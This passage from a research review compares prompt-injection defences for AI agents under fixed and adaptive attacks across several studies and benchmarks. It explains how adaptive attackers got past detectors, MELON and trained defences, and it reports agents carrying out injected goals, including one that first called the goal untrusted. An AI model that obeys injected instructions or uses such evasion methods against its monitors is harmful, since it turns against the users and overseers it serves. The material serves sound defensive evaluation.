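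The other four defences have their own tests. Against the two jailbreak defences, attacks found by reinforcement learning reached an ASR of 98% for RPO and 100% for Circuit Breakers on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. StruQ, which trains a model to separate instructions from data, failed in every case, although the attacker only had to make the model print a set phrase. For Data Sentinel, the attacker had to make a model do spam detection instead of sentiment analysis, or the reverse, without being detected. The hijacked model's accuracy on the attacker's task was over 80%, about the same as for an undefended model. Data Sentinel's designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks in tests that included some adaptive ones.

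Against GPT-5 Mini, the template failed in all 80 cases, with or without a defence, so a fixed benchmark would have given all eight configurations the same perfect score.

| Defence on GPT-5 Mini | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, adaptive attack | Median queries to first success | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% | 58 | 72% |
| Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 | 76% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 0% | 69% | 38 | 75% |
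| Protect AI | 0% | 81% | 81 | 42% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 82 | 54% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 75% | 45 | 77% |
| Model Armor | 0% | 56% | 76 | 61% |
| MELON | 0% | 71% | 110 | 66% |

The median leaves out the cases in which all 800 queries failed, so it somewhat understates how many queries the attack needed. Still, successful attacks usually took about a hundred queries or fewer.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness over the undefended model. That fits their results for Gemini and Llama, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the adaptive ASR from 75% to 47% without reducing utility. With 80 cases per configuration, a 28-point gap is probably not due to chance. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise the ASR on GPT-5 Mini too. This is plausible, since they ran the search only once per case and separate runs vary a lot, but they did not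 test it.

### Why each family failed

The prompting defences make the user's request more prominent. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after the tool output. These defences would help against injections that distract the agent from its task, but many successful injections presented the attacker's goal as a step the task required. Paying more attention to the task gave the agent no extra reason to refuse them.

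StruQ and MetaSecAlign train a model to ignore injections generated in advance, which teaches it to resist injections in those styles but not necessarily others. The reinforcement-learning attacker usually got past such defences by imitating text with higher authority. Training on attacks computed beforehand had also given image classifiers little protection. They became meaningfully robust only when training searched for new attacks against the current model at every step.

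Detectors classify a text mostly out of context. Many of the injections that passed looked like ordinary office notes, with no obvious attempt to override anything, and whether such a note is malicious depends on what the user asked for. A stricter threshold would catch more injections but would also flag more legitimate notes, and there was already little room for more false positives. Protect AI and PIGuard each cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's benign utility from 74% to 39%. That is a large loss even in exchange for PIGuard's adaptive ASR of 71%, the lowest on that model.

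The secret-knowledge defences run a hidden check. Data Sentinel asks a separate model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the input, and treats a missing key as a sign that the input has taken control of the model. The attacker's texts changed the meaning of the task without affecting this behaviour. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the tool output rather than the user's request. An injection escapes detection if it works only in the run with the real request. The search often found such texts by accident, which explains how the attack reached an ASR of 76% without any knowledge of MELON. Giving the attacker a description of the design raised the ASR by about 19 percentage points, to 95%.

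One of the two causes that He and colleagues give for these failures is that each defence bases its decision on some feature of the tool output, such as its wording or the behaviour it induces. The attacker controls that output, so they can change the feature and keep the same goal. He and colleagues propose checking whether the agent's next action follows from the user's request, which the attacker can't rewrite. Their explanation fits the detectors and MELON well, but it fits the prompting defences less well because those don't classify anything and rely on the model to follow one instruction over another.

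The other cause is that the attacks used to train a defence cover too few strategies. Generating them with an adaptive attacker doesn't necessarily help, because such an attacker tends to repeat whatever worked first. When He and colleagues added such attacks to the training data for Qwen3-4B, the attack success rate for one family of attacks left out of the data rose from 25.7% before training to 30.7% afterwards.

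### People and automated search

In 29 of the scenarios, the search and the human participants attacked the same combination of task, model and defence. The search succeeded in 69% of them within 800 queries. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded.

The comparison favours the humans, since up to several hundred people attempted each scenario independently and the search had one run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. This suggests that in 2025 a good automated search was about as effective as a strong individual, and that a crowd of people found attacks that one run of the search missed. The crowd is probably the more relevant opponent for defenders of popular products. The result also means that a defence with an ASR of 69% under automated search may have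 no secure cases.

Some of the competition's success rates are easy to misread. With PromptGuard installed, 23.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, compared with 9.3% without it. MELON lowered the rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning enabled from 11.1% to 0.4%. These are percentages of submissions, not test cases, and each defence faced only one pair of tasks. Participants earned more points for shorter texts, so someone who had found a working injection had a reason to submit many trimmed versions of it. A high rate may therefore reflect one person's repeated submissions. PromptGuard almost certainly doesn't help attackers, and MELON's low rate is consistent with people getting past it 69 times.

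### A second test of the same defences

He et al. ran a similar experiment in June 2026, testing seven published defences and their own, RETA, against six automated attacks. For each published defence, they compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, the average attack success rate across the seven defences was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher with adaptive attacks.

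The fixed average covers all 420 cases, while the adaptive average covers only 40 chosen for their vulnerability. He and colleagues took ten from each AgentDojo setting, using only cases in which at least one of six simple fixed attacks had hijacked the undefended model, and preferring those in which the agent could also finish the user's task. Part of the rise must come from this selection, because the highest ASR on Qwen3-4B rose from 46.2% to 57.5% even with no defence to adapt to. That increase is over half of the average rise for the defended agents. The selection matters less for the defences with the best fixed scores. PIGuard's highest ASR rose from 5.7% to 50.0%, far more than the selection alone would explain. Prompt Sandwiching barely changed, from 25.5% to 27.5%.

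One of the six adaptive attacks copies the design and default settings of the search by Nasr and colleagues, with a smaller budget of 200 queries. This allows a rough comparison between the two experiments:

| Defence | Nasr and colleagues: search on Llama 3.3 70B | He and colleagues: search on Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 57.5% |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 52.5% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 100% | 27.5% |
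| PromptGuard | 99% | 57.5% |
| PIGuard | 61% | 50.0% |
| MELON | 95% | 30.0% |
| MetaSecAlign | 96% | 25.0% |

The ranking of the defences differs between the two columns, as do their ASRs. PIGuard is the best defence in the first column, but in the second it is well behind Prompt Sandwiching, which provided no protection in the first. A company choosing between these two by adaptive ASR would pick a different one depending on which paper it read.

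The attack search behind the second column was probably weak. He and colleagues ran the undefended Qwen3-4B deterministically, so by the selection rule, replaying six simple texts should hijack it in all 40 cases. Their best adaptive attack hijacked it in only 57.5%. The scores in that column are therefore loose lower bounds on what a better attack could achieve.

RETA trains a model to reason before every tool call about whether the call follows from the user's request. On Qwen3-4B, no adaptive attack succeeded against it in more than 3 of 40 cases (7.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 20%). Two attacks never succeeded, but zero out of 40 is still compatible with a true rate of about 7%. RETA clearly did better than MetaSecAlign against the same six attacks, and its design addresses both suspected causes of the earlier failures. But MetaSecAlign also seemed effective until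 it was tested with a search that used a stronger model and four times the budget, and the published tests of RETA include no comparable attack.

He et al. report that in some successful attacks on RETA, the model wrote that the injected goal was untrusted and then carried it out anyway. In other runs, it refused to use information from a document even though the user's task required it. RETA's utility under adaptive attack was 55.8%, compared with 69.2% for MetaSecAlign. On harmless Slack tasks, it used about 22,600 tokens, while the undefended model used 13,000.

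### Adaptive tests by a defence's designers

RETA is one of many recent defences whose designers ran the adaptive test themselves. Tests labelled "adaptive" vary widely in effort. *MINE* (2026) describes a filter that removes suspicious passages from documents before a model answers questions about them. Its adaptive attacker knows the algorithm and all its settings, and places two on-topic passages at opposite ends of the document to get two chances of passing the filter. With Llama 3.1 70B, the ASR was 4.76% on short documents and 23.2% on long ones. The attack takes the filter's design into account, which is better than replaying an old template. But as described, the attacker chooses one strategy in advance and doesn't revise it after seeing what the filter removes, so the test is closer to a fixed attack set written with knowledge of the defence.

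An automated attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. Dhouib and colleagues tried PISmith, a published reinforcement-learning attack, on their models. For most combinations of model and defence, the reward stayed at exactly zero, so the attack had no partial success to learn from. They left these runs out of their results instead of reporting an ASR near 0% under adaptive attack, writing that a failed optimisation run is not evidence of robustness. In the experiment by He and colleagues, PISmith hijacked the undefended Qwen3-4B in only 25% of cases and the undefended Llama 3.1 8B in 5%, so even a completed run with a low score is weak evidence of robustness.

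As a simple check, designers could report the adaptive attack's ASR on the undefended model. An ASR of 2% with the defence means very little if it was only 5% without it, but a low score would be impressive if the undefended ASR was 100%, as it was for Nasr and colleagues on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### How often attacks work on undefended agents

Hofer and colleagues provide a baseline of this sort. In June 2026 they tested automated attacks on agents with no added defence, using 80 AgentDojo task pairs: five user tasks and four attacker goals from each of the four settings. Nasr and colleagues also used 80 cases, but theirs were a different set that included no banking tasks. Hofer and colleagues compared GCG, which requires the model's weights, with a black-box tree search in which GPT-5 writes injections and uses the agent's responses to write new ones.

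On Qwen3-4B, the best version of the tree search had an ASR of 45.2%, and the best version of GCG had 24.1%. Access to the model's weights seems to have helped GCG little. When Hofer and colleagues replaced the gradient signal with random token choices, the attack worked about as well, with an ASR of around 33% against 25% on the two settings they tried. Zhan and colleagues had used gradients to raise the ASR above 50% against every defence, but their agents had to produce only one or two tool calls in a simulated exchange, whereas in AgentDojo the agent has to execute the right calls with the right arguments.

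GPT-5 was much harder to attack. Hofer and colleagues repeated each optimisation four times from different random starts and tried each resulting text six times, for 24 trials per task pair. The attack succeeded in 4.7% of all trials (the ASR), but at least one of the four attempts succeeded on 30% of the pairs (Success@4).

Success@4 must allow more than four trials per pair. With only one trial for each of the four texts, an average success rate of 4.7% could compromise at most 4 × 4.7% = 18.8% of pairs, but 30% were compromised. A pair therefore seems to count as compromised if any of its 24 trials works. If all pairs were equally hard and the trials independent, 24 trials at 4.7% would compromise nearly 70% of pairs. The actual share is lower because the successes are concentrated in the more vulnerable pairs. Another version of the search, which wrote a separate injection for each pair,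 had almost the same ASR of 4.5% but compromised only about 14% of pairs.

This matters for comparisons with Nasr and colleagues, who calculate ASR by counting a case as lost if any text in a search of up to 800 queries works. Their 75% for an undefended GPT-5 Mini is more comparable to the 30% for GPT-5 than to the 4.7%. The remaining gap could come from the model, the larger query budget or the choice of tasks. Neither experiment supports the conclusion that GPT-5 is sixteen times as secure as GPT-5 Mini, which a direct comparison of 4.7% with 75% would suggest.

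The attacks by Hofer and colleagues were also weaker than they could have been. The tree search used GPT-5 Mini to judge whether each attempt was succeeding, and on Qwen3-4B only 52.3% of the attempts it judged successful had actually succeeded. Since the search stops once the judge labels an attempt successful, it must sometimes have stopped too early. The choice of attacking model mattered even more. When GPT-5 Mini wrote the injections instead of GPT-5, the ASR of the best attack fell from 45.2% to 10.7% on Qwen3-4B, and from 4.7% to 0.4% on GPT-5. An adaptive ASR will therefore become outdated as attackers get better models.

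### Transfer from small models to large ones

Hofer and colleagues found that injections developed on a small open model mostly don't work against commercial models. If they did, limits on queries would give little protection. The team tested seven other models with GCG texts that had succeeded on Qwen3-4B. Larger Qwen models were still vulnerable, with ASRs between 22% and 36%. The ASR was below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

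This is good news for the developers of frontier models, but it covers only GCG's strings of near-random tokens, all developed on a single model. Hofer and colleagues did not report the same test for the readable texts from the tree search, which might transfer better because they depend less on one model's quirks. Some indirect evidence suggests otherwise. Texts that claimed special authority worked well on Qwen3-4B but largely failed on GPT-5, where the successful injections looked like normal contents of the document. An attacker who practised only on Qwen would therefore probably learn a style that works poorly on GPT-5. GPT-5 also often asked the user a question before acting, which stopped attacks that relied on the agent proceeding alone.

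### Old models and generous access

Most of the models in these experiments were small or are now old. Vicuna-7B dates from 2023, and Qwen3-4B is small enough to run on a laptop. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were frontier models in 2025 but are no longer. In November 2026, Kurakin and colleagues tested current models with Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker. The most robust defender, also Gemini 4 Argon, had an attack resistance rate of 87% at 150 queries and 66% at the maximum budget. Nasr and colleagues' search had hijacked an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro in every case, with a median of 13 queries. The cases and attacks differ, but a change this large suggests that models have become considerably harder to hijack, even though attackers have improved too. The 2025 percentages probably overstate the risk for an agent built on the best current model, but they remain relevant for the many agents that run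 on small, cheap models.

The attackers in these studies also had more access than most criminals would have. Zhan and colleagues could read the weights of the agent and the detector. The search by Nasr and colleagues received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which showed whether the attempts were getting closer to success. In nearly all the tests, the attacker could watch the agent's tool calls and try again dozens or hundreds of times.

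Some of the advantages given to the attacker matter less than they seem. Hofer and colleagues found that having the model's weights didn't help. Knowing the user's exact request didn't help much either on Qwen3-4B, where a single template written to work across many tasks had an ASR of 45.2%, compared with 44.6% for texts tailored to each task. On GPT-5, however, the general template never worked in the travel setting, which Hofer and colleagues had excluded from the template's training. The number of attempts does matter, as the drop from 87% to 66% for Gemini 4 Argon shows.

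The studies are hard to compare because there is no standard adaptive attack. Kurakin and colleagues found it difficult to compare earlier attacks with their own because reproducible implementations were lacking. They did run one public attack as a baseline against a version of Gemini Flash with its provider's defences switched on, and it succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios. Their own attack, using the same attacking model, succeeded in 6 of the 80 within 25 queries. A developer testing this system with an adaptive attack could therefore truthfully report a success rate of either 2.5% or 7.5%, depending on which attack they used.

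## Benchmarks that search for new attacks during the test

There is no standard adaptive attack, so several groups have built their own into their benchmarks. Their software writes new injections while the test runs and revises the ones that fail. A developer can test a new defence without designing an attack by hand, and recognising texts that have been public for years does not improve a defence's score. The scores are still hard to interpret because they depend on how good the attacking software is.

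### The loop and what stays fixed

These benchmarks automate the loop that Nasr and colleagues used. An attacking language model proposes an injection, and the software tests it on the defended agent and scores the result. The model then revises the injection until it works or the query budget runs out.

Only the wording of the injection changes between attempts. The user's task, the attacker's goal, the location of the injection and the success check stay the same. A real attacker could also poison a different document or settle for a different goal, but these tests don't cover those options.

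Three benchmarks show the main design choices. AutoDojo comes from Ma and colleagues. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) presents Security Arena. Kurakin and colleagues published Google DeepMind's benchmark in November 2026.

| | AutoDojo | Security Arena | Google DeepMind's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test material | 389 AgentDojo cases, 560 AgentDyn cases | 21 scenarios | 100 scenarios |
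| Attempts | 6 new texts per goal and location | 15 rounds | 320 queries |
| What the attacker sees | Number of successes | The defender's replies and the result of the check | The agent's actions and a partial score |
| When a case is lost | The attacker's best text works on it | Any round succeeds | Any query succeeds |

The last row affects what the percentages mean. In AutoDojo, the attacker plants one text without knowing what the user will ask, so the software tries each text on every user task that reads the same document. An ASR of 28% means the best texts hijack 28% of cases on average. In the other two benchmarks, the attacker works on one case at a time and needs to succeed only once.

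This loop can also start from attacks collected elsewhere. BrowseSafe-Adapt, the adaptive part of *BrowseSafe++*, starts with injections found on web pages and revises them. AdaptiveVPI applies the same loop to instructions hidden in images.

### AutoDojo on ten defences

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five main target models. They used three task suites from AgentDojo and three from AgentDyn, whose tasks are longer and more open-ended. The attacking model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had information about the general families of defence but not about which one was running. For comparison, they ran AgentDojo's strongest fixed attack template.

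These are the results for GPT-4o-mini on the 389 AgentDojo cases:

| Defence | Family | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, AutoDojo | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder | Prompt wording | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt wording | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
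| Protect AI | Detector | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | Sanitiser | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Progent | Limits on actions | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | Limits on actions | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| ROPE | Limits on actions | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | Limits on actions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

PIGuard had the largest rise, from no hijacked cases to 109. Of those, 81 were in the banking suite, where its ASR was 56.3%, compared with 15.2% in Slack and 8.6% in travel. The other four models had lower ASRs behind PIGuard, between 0.8% and 10.5%. The 28% ASR therefore describes a weak combination of model, defence and setting. But the fixed attack had given PIGuard an ASR of 0.0% on all five models, which was too low in every case.

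Progent uses a language model to turn the user's request into a policy on which tool calls the agent may make, and ordinary code enforces it. Rewording an injection doesn't help the attacker if the policy forbids the call they want. This explains why the search made no progress on GPT-4o-mini. On the other models, the attack success rate against Progent was at most 4.6%.

That result is good evidence that Progent works against an attacker who doesn't know about it, but weaker evidence that it works against one who does. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a harder test for this family of defences, in which the attacker knows the policy and attacks the monitor itself. It treats a near-zero success rate as evidence of real progress only under an attack of that strength. The AutoDojo attacks were also at a small disadvantage because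 they had adapted to a slightly different defence from the one scored. To save money, Ma and colleagues ran Progent and DRIFT with a cheaper helper model during the search and switched to GPT-4o for the final scores.

Progent also reduced utility much more on AgentDyn than on AgentDojo. On AgentDojo, the agent failed 2 of the 38 user tasks it could complete without Progent. On AgentDyn, benign utility with GPT-4o-mini fell from 46.7% to 6.7%.

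### Why the search can score below the fixed attack

On an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, the fixed template hijacked 50.4% of cases and AutoDojo hijacked 34.7%. The fixed template also did better against several weak defences, which seems strange because AutoDojo adapts its attacks.

The AutoDojo score can be lower than the fixed score partly because AutoDojo is not allowed to return a known attack, a rule meant to measure what newly written attacks add. The new texts are also subtler than the template, which is a blunt command. Subtlety helps against a filter, but if nothing filters the text and the model obeys blunt commands, a subtle text is a weaker command. A drop from the fixed score to the AutoDojo score is therefore not evidence that a defence resists adaptation.

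Giving the attacker more information can also make its attacks less successful. When Ma and colleagues told the attacking model why each attempt had failed and showed it PIGuard's internal scores, the ASR on GPT-4o-mini fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. They think the model focused too much on passing the filter and wrote texts that no longer directed the agent well. Nasr and colleagues also gave detector scores to their search method, but it still reached an ASR of 71% against PIGuard, with up to 800 queries per case. Ma and colleagues allowed six attempts, which may be too few for the attacker to recover from a bad change to its approach.

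Other changes to the search made less difference. The ASR against PIGuard was 26.0% after two iterations and 30.8% after twelve, and replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with either of two DeepSeek models lowered it by two or three points. Ma and colleagues ran each configuration once and warn against interpreting small differences. But in the travel suite, the ASR nearly doubled, from 8.6% to 15.7%, when the attacker could learn which user requests an injection worked on and tailor a text to each.

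### Loosely specified requests

Ma and colleagues also sorted the user tasks by how much they leave to outside content. A *fully specified* request names the action and its details, such as changing an address to one given in the prompt. A *parameter-open* request names the action but leaves details to a document, such as paying a bill whose amount and payee are in a file. An *action-open* request, such as doing everything on an online to-do list, doesn't name the action.

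On GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded more often when the request was looser:

| Defence | Action-open (24 cases) | Parameter-open (238 cases) | Fully specified (127 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 60.5% | 32.3% |
| PIGuard | 54.2% | 31.1% | 17.3% |
| Protect AI | 45.8% | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| DataFilter | 54.2% | 38.2% | 20.5% |
| Progent | 8.3% | 10.1% | 3.1% |

The proposed explanation is that a user who delegates the decision has told the agent to act on what it reads. An injection made of ordinary-looking data can then lead the agent to the attacker's goal, and a filter that searches for instruction-like text has little to find. Progent avoids the problem on many of these tasks by allowing only tools that read information, because the request gives it no reason to permit others. Still, 5 of the 24 action-open cases got past it on DeepSeek V4 Flash.

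The size of the effect is uncertain. The 24 action-open cases come from only four user tasks, none in the travel suite, while 91 of the 127 fully specified cases are travel cases. Travel cases were generally hard to attack. PIGuard lost only 12 travel cases in total, so at least 10 of its 22 losses on fully specified tasks were among the 36 banking cases. That is a loss rate of at least about 28% in banking, well above the 17.3% in the table. Some of the apparent effect of vague requests therefore comes from the setting.

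AgentDyn has more action-open tasks (twelve) and gives mixed support. In its coding and shopping suites, the ASR reached 77.8% on action-open tasks but never exceeded 25.4% on fully specified ones. In the third suite, which covers everyday errands, attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded in more than 66% of cases in every category. Ma and colleagues suspect that the agent makes similar tool calls there whatever the user asks, and so reads similar amounts of untrusted text. If so, vague requests may be risky partly because they make an agent read more of that text.

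Even if this finding is only roughly right, it affects how benchmark averages should be interpreted. Only 6% of the AgentDojo cases are action-open, but people often use agents so that they don't have to spell everything out. If a company's requests were 50% action-open, 40% parameter-open and 10% fully specified, the rates in the table would give PIGuard an ASR of about 41% instead of 28%, with the same attack and defence.

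### Fifteen rounds in Security Arena

Jain and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains from each additional round. They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders, and ran five battles for every pairing in each of the 21 scenarios, 945 in total. The attacker remembered earlier rounds, while the defender started each round in a fresh session, as a product would if someone kept sending it new emails.

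They then scored the same battles at several cut-offs:

| Rounds counted | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

All three models would have looked almost perfectly secure if the test had stopped after the first round. Jain and colleagues limited the test to 15 rounds because of computing costs, and the attack success rates were still rising in the last round.

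A control experiment tested whether the gain came from learning or just from repetition. On three scenarios, attackers with 15 attempts who could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies won 13 of 36 battles. Attackers with the same number of attempts but no memory won none of 36. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender had approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but excluding them still leaves a clear difference of 11 wins to none.

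The percentages are less reliable than the trend. The checks look for prohibited output, and no tool runs. Scanning the whole reply raises the number of successful attacks from 108 to 152. For the same 15 rounds, Jain and colleagues give 8.3% to 19.0% in the ICML 2026 listing but 7.9% to 16.8% in the full paper.

Only 11 of the 21 scenarios are classed as indirect injection. The rest include requests for confidential data and attempts to extract the system prompt. On the 11 indirect-injection scenarios, the ASR was 6.7% for Opus, 12.7% for GPT-5.4 and 24.2% for Gemini, a wider gap between Opus and Gemini than in the overall figures. One scenario, in which the attacker tries to get a referral code into a customer-service reply, accounts for 30 of the 72 successes on these scenarios. Its check counts a reply to the attacker's own support ticket as a success, though such a reply would harm nobody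 else.

A model can be much weaker in a particular scenario than its average score suggests. In one scenario, a coding assistant has another user's password in its context. Opus leaked the password in 9 of 15 battles, while the other two models each did so once. In another, a paper's author slips invented reviewer scores into a reply to the reviewers. Gemini accepted them in 8 of 15 battles, while the others never did. Larger follow-up experiments found the same two differences. Opus and GPT-5.4 have similar overall scores, so those scores would be little help to a company choosing between them for an agent that handles passwords.

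Jain and colleagues recommend pooling attackers because three together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, but the three also ran three times as many battles, which weakens the comparison. The pooled total is exactly the sum of their separate totals, so the best attacker would have found more if it had run all those battles itself at the same success rate. A better reason to use several attackers is that results from only one can be misleading. Opus would have had an ASR of 2.9% with GPT-5.4 as the only attacker and 14.3% with Opus itself as the only attacker.

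The researchers also replayed 62 successful attack sequences unchanged. The sequences worked in 67.2% of trials against the model they had originally defeated, but in only 11.8% against the other two models. Attacks saved from an adaptive test therefore become another fixed attack set, and a new model's resistance to them is weak evidence of how it would do against a fresh search.

### Google DeepMind's swarm of attackers

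Google DeepMind's test uses more computing power and stronger models. Kurakin and colleagues had Gemini generate 249 imaginary tools in 53 domains, such as banking, recipes and home lighting, and combined them into 100 scenarios. In one, the user asks the agent to book a tutoring session, while the attacker wants the agent to enter a particular blood pressure and heart rate in a health tracker.

The injection goes into the last tool response before the agent would normally answer, and only the agent's next turn is scored. The attack gets 0.4 points if the agent calls the tool the attacker wants, and up to 0.6 more if the arguments are correct. It succeeds only with a score above 0.99, which in practice requires every number to be right and text arguments to match almost exactly. The attacker can see from the partial score when an attempt was close.

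The attacker is 16 copies of one model, in eight teams of two. Each copy can test 20 injections, for a total of 320. It can also see the best attempts so far and read notes from the other copies. The teams start with descriptions of approaches that worked against an older Gemini model.

The table gives the attack resistance rate (ARR) for each pairing. The Gemini models ran without the separate safety filters that Google adds in its products.

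| Defender | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 7% | 5% | 1% |
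| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6% | 3% | 1% | 1% |

A developer who could attack Gemini 4 Argon only with the Flash models would have reported that it stopped every attack. With Argon itself as the attacker, attacks succeeded in 13 scenarios within the first 150 queries and in another 21 over the remaining 170. Successes were not becoming rarer as the number of queries grew, so the share of scenarios that held would probably drop well below 66% with a larger budget.

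In a second set of runs, Argon's ARR was between 96.7% and 100% against three open-weight attackers and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Both sets include 3.8 Flash attacking 3.6 Flash, with an ARR of 11% in one and 17% in the other. Gaps of a few points in the table are therefore not meaningful, but the drops caused by a stronger attacker are far larger.

The three Flash generations attacked about equally well, and nearly all the improvement in attack strength came with Argon. Kurakin and colleagues note that Argon also scores much higher than the other attackers on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit software flaws. A connection between the two results is plausible, but five attackers are too few to establish it.

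Reading the defender's reasoning also helps the attacker. When Gemini 3.8 Flash could see Argon's private reasoning, Argon's ARR at 150 queries fell from 100% to 92%. A developer who hides the reasoning during testing but displays it in the product has tested the model under easier conditions than it will face in use.

### Whether harmless goals measure security

Kurakin and colleagues chose goals that are a nuisance at worst, such as recording a stranger's heart rate, so that a model can't pass just by refusing whatever looks criminal. They also argue that a series of individually harmless steps can do serious damage. For example, listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are all routine administrative tasks, but together they amount to a ransomware attack.

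A model that logs a false heart rate might still refuse to empty a bank account, so an ARR of 66% may exaggerate the danger from attackers who want money or data. Published results don't show whether it does. GLM-5.3's attacks on Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded in about 89% of the synthetic scenarios within 150 queries, but in only 7.5% of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 queries. The AgentDojo run used malicious goals, fewer queries and a model with its provider's extra defences switched on, and any of these could explain the gap. Running the same 100 scenarios with harmful goals would test this much more directly.

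The test could also understate the danger, because its attack goals are unrelated to the user's request and so should be easier to recognise as foreign. An attack that tries to change the account number on a bill is much closer to what the user wants, and AutoDojo's results suggest that such attacks are harder to stop.

Harmless goals are a good way to measure whether a model can tell whose instructions to follow. That ability matters because a model without it depends on noticing that an action is harmful, and attackers can disguise harm. But the ARR does not estimate how often attackers would manage to steal something.

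### Attackers who learn from one case to the next

Most adaptive tests start a new search for attacks on each case. Kurakin and colleagues instead let the attackers add each successful approach to a shared database and reuse it in later scenarios. They tested this against Gemini 3.8 Flash with a query budget of 150.

| Attacker | Database prepared in advance, unchanged during the test | Database empty throughout | Database empty at first, updated after each success |
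|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 91% | 61% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 34% | 35% | 5% |

The original table doesn't label its rows as attackers or defenders. They are almost certainly attackers, since the defender was the same throughout and the table's 73% and 34% figures match the earlier results for these two attackers.

For Argon, learning during the test reduced the defender's ARR from 35% to 5%. The database prepared in advance made almost no difference, perhaps because the approaches in it had worked on an older model and Argon could find equally good ones by itself. Recent experience with this particular defender seems to have helped instead.

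Real attackers can gain the same experience, because thousands of companies may use the same model and attackers can try an approach that works on one company against the others. A test that erases the attacker's memory after every case leaves out this learning, so its ARR will be too high. Even the 5% is an average over the whole run, including early scenarios in which the attackers had learned little.

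When attackers learn from earlier scenarios, the result for each scenario depends on which ones came before it, so 100 scenarios are no longer 100 independent trials. Repeating the run with the scenarios in a different order would show how much the order affects the results.

### Several attackers on one target

*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compared AutoDojo with three other adaptive attackers on the same targets. The first, the paper's own AutoPI, either works through a published catalogue of 132 ways to construct an injection or repeatedly rewrites AgentDojo's template. The second, PIMiner, builds a library of approaches before the test. The third, from Climbing the Hill, is trained by reinforcement learning.

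Every attacker except AutoDojo had roughly the same computing budget on Qwen3.6-35B, including any training. AutoDojo used about three times that amount. The figures below are attack success rates on AgentDojo without its workspace suite.

| Attacker | Qwen3.6-35B (389 cases) | Claude Haiku 5.5 (57 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 24.6% | 7.0% |
| AutoDojo | 62.2% | 7.0% |
| AutoPI, catalogue | 73.6% | 10.5% |
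| PIMiner | 81.7% | 8.8% |
| AutoPI, rewriting the template | 86.9% | 10.5% |
| Climbing the Hill | 96.9% | 8.8% |

A developer testing Qwen without defences would get a different impression of the model from each adaptive attacker. PIMiner had an advantage because it had learned from earlier attempts on this model and benchmark, but the results vary widely even without PIMiner.

The attackers are nearly tied on Haiku 5.5, with four to six successes each. Haiku may be robust, or all the attackers may be too weak to reveal its flaws, since none of them used a frontier model to write injections. Gemini 4 Argon looked perfect until a stronger model attacked it. Damianakis and Psounis did not vary the attacking model, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

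A high ASR can also come from repeating the same trick. Climbing the Hill hijacked about twice as many AgentDojo cases as AutoPI's catalogue method, but its successful attacks covered 21 of the catalogue's 34 techniques, compared with 31 for AutoPI. This measure favours AutoPI because it uses the catalogue to write its attacks, but AutoPI still led when the researchers compared equal numbers of successes.

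Narrow searches can miss serious weaknesses. Damianakis and Psounis cite a result from Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4, in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios at 150 attempts. The model resisted in only 36% when the attacker was restricted to one particular technique. The general attacker could also have used that technique, but evidently didn't use it enough. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) makes the related point about test material that success on one benchmark does not establish that a defence covers the wider range of possible attacks.

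### Ageing, secrecy and cost

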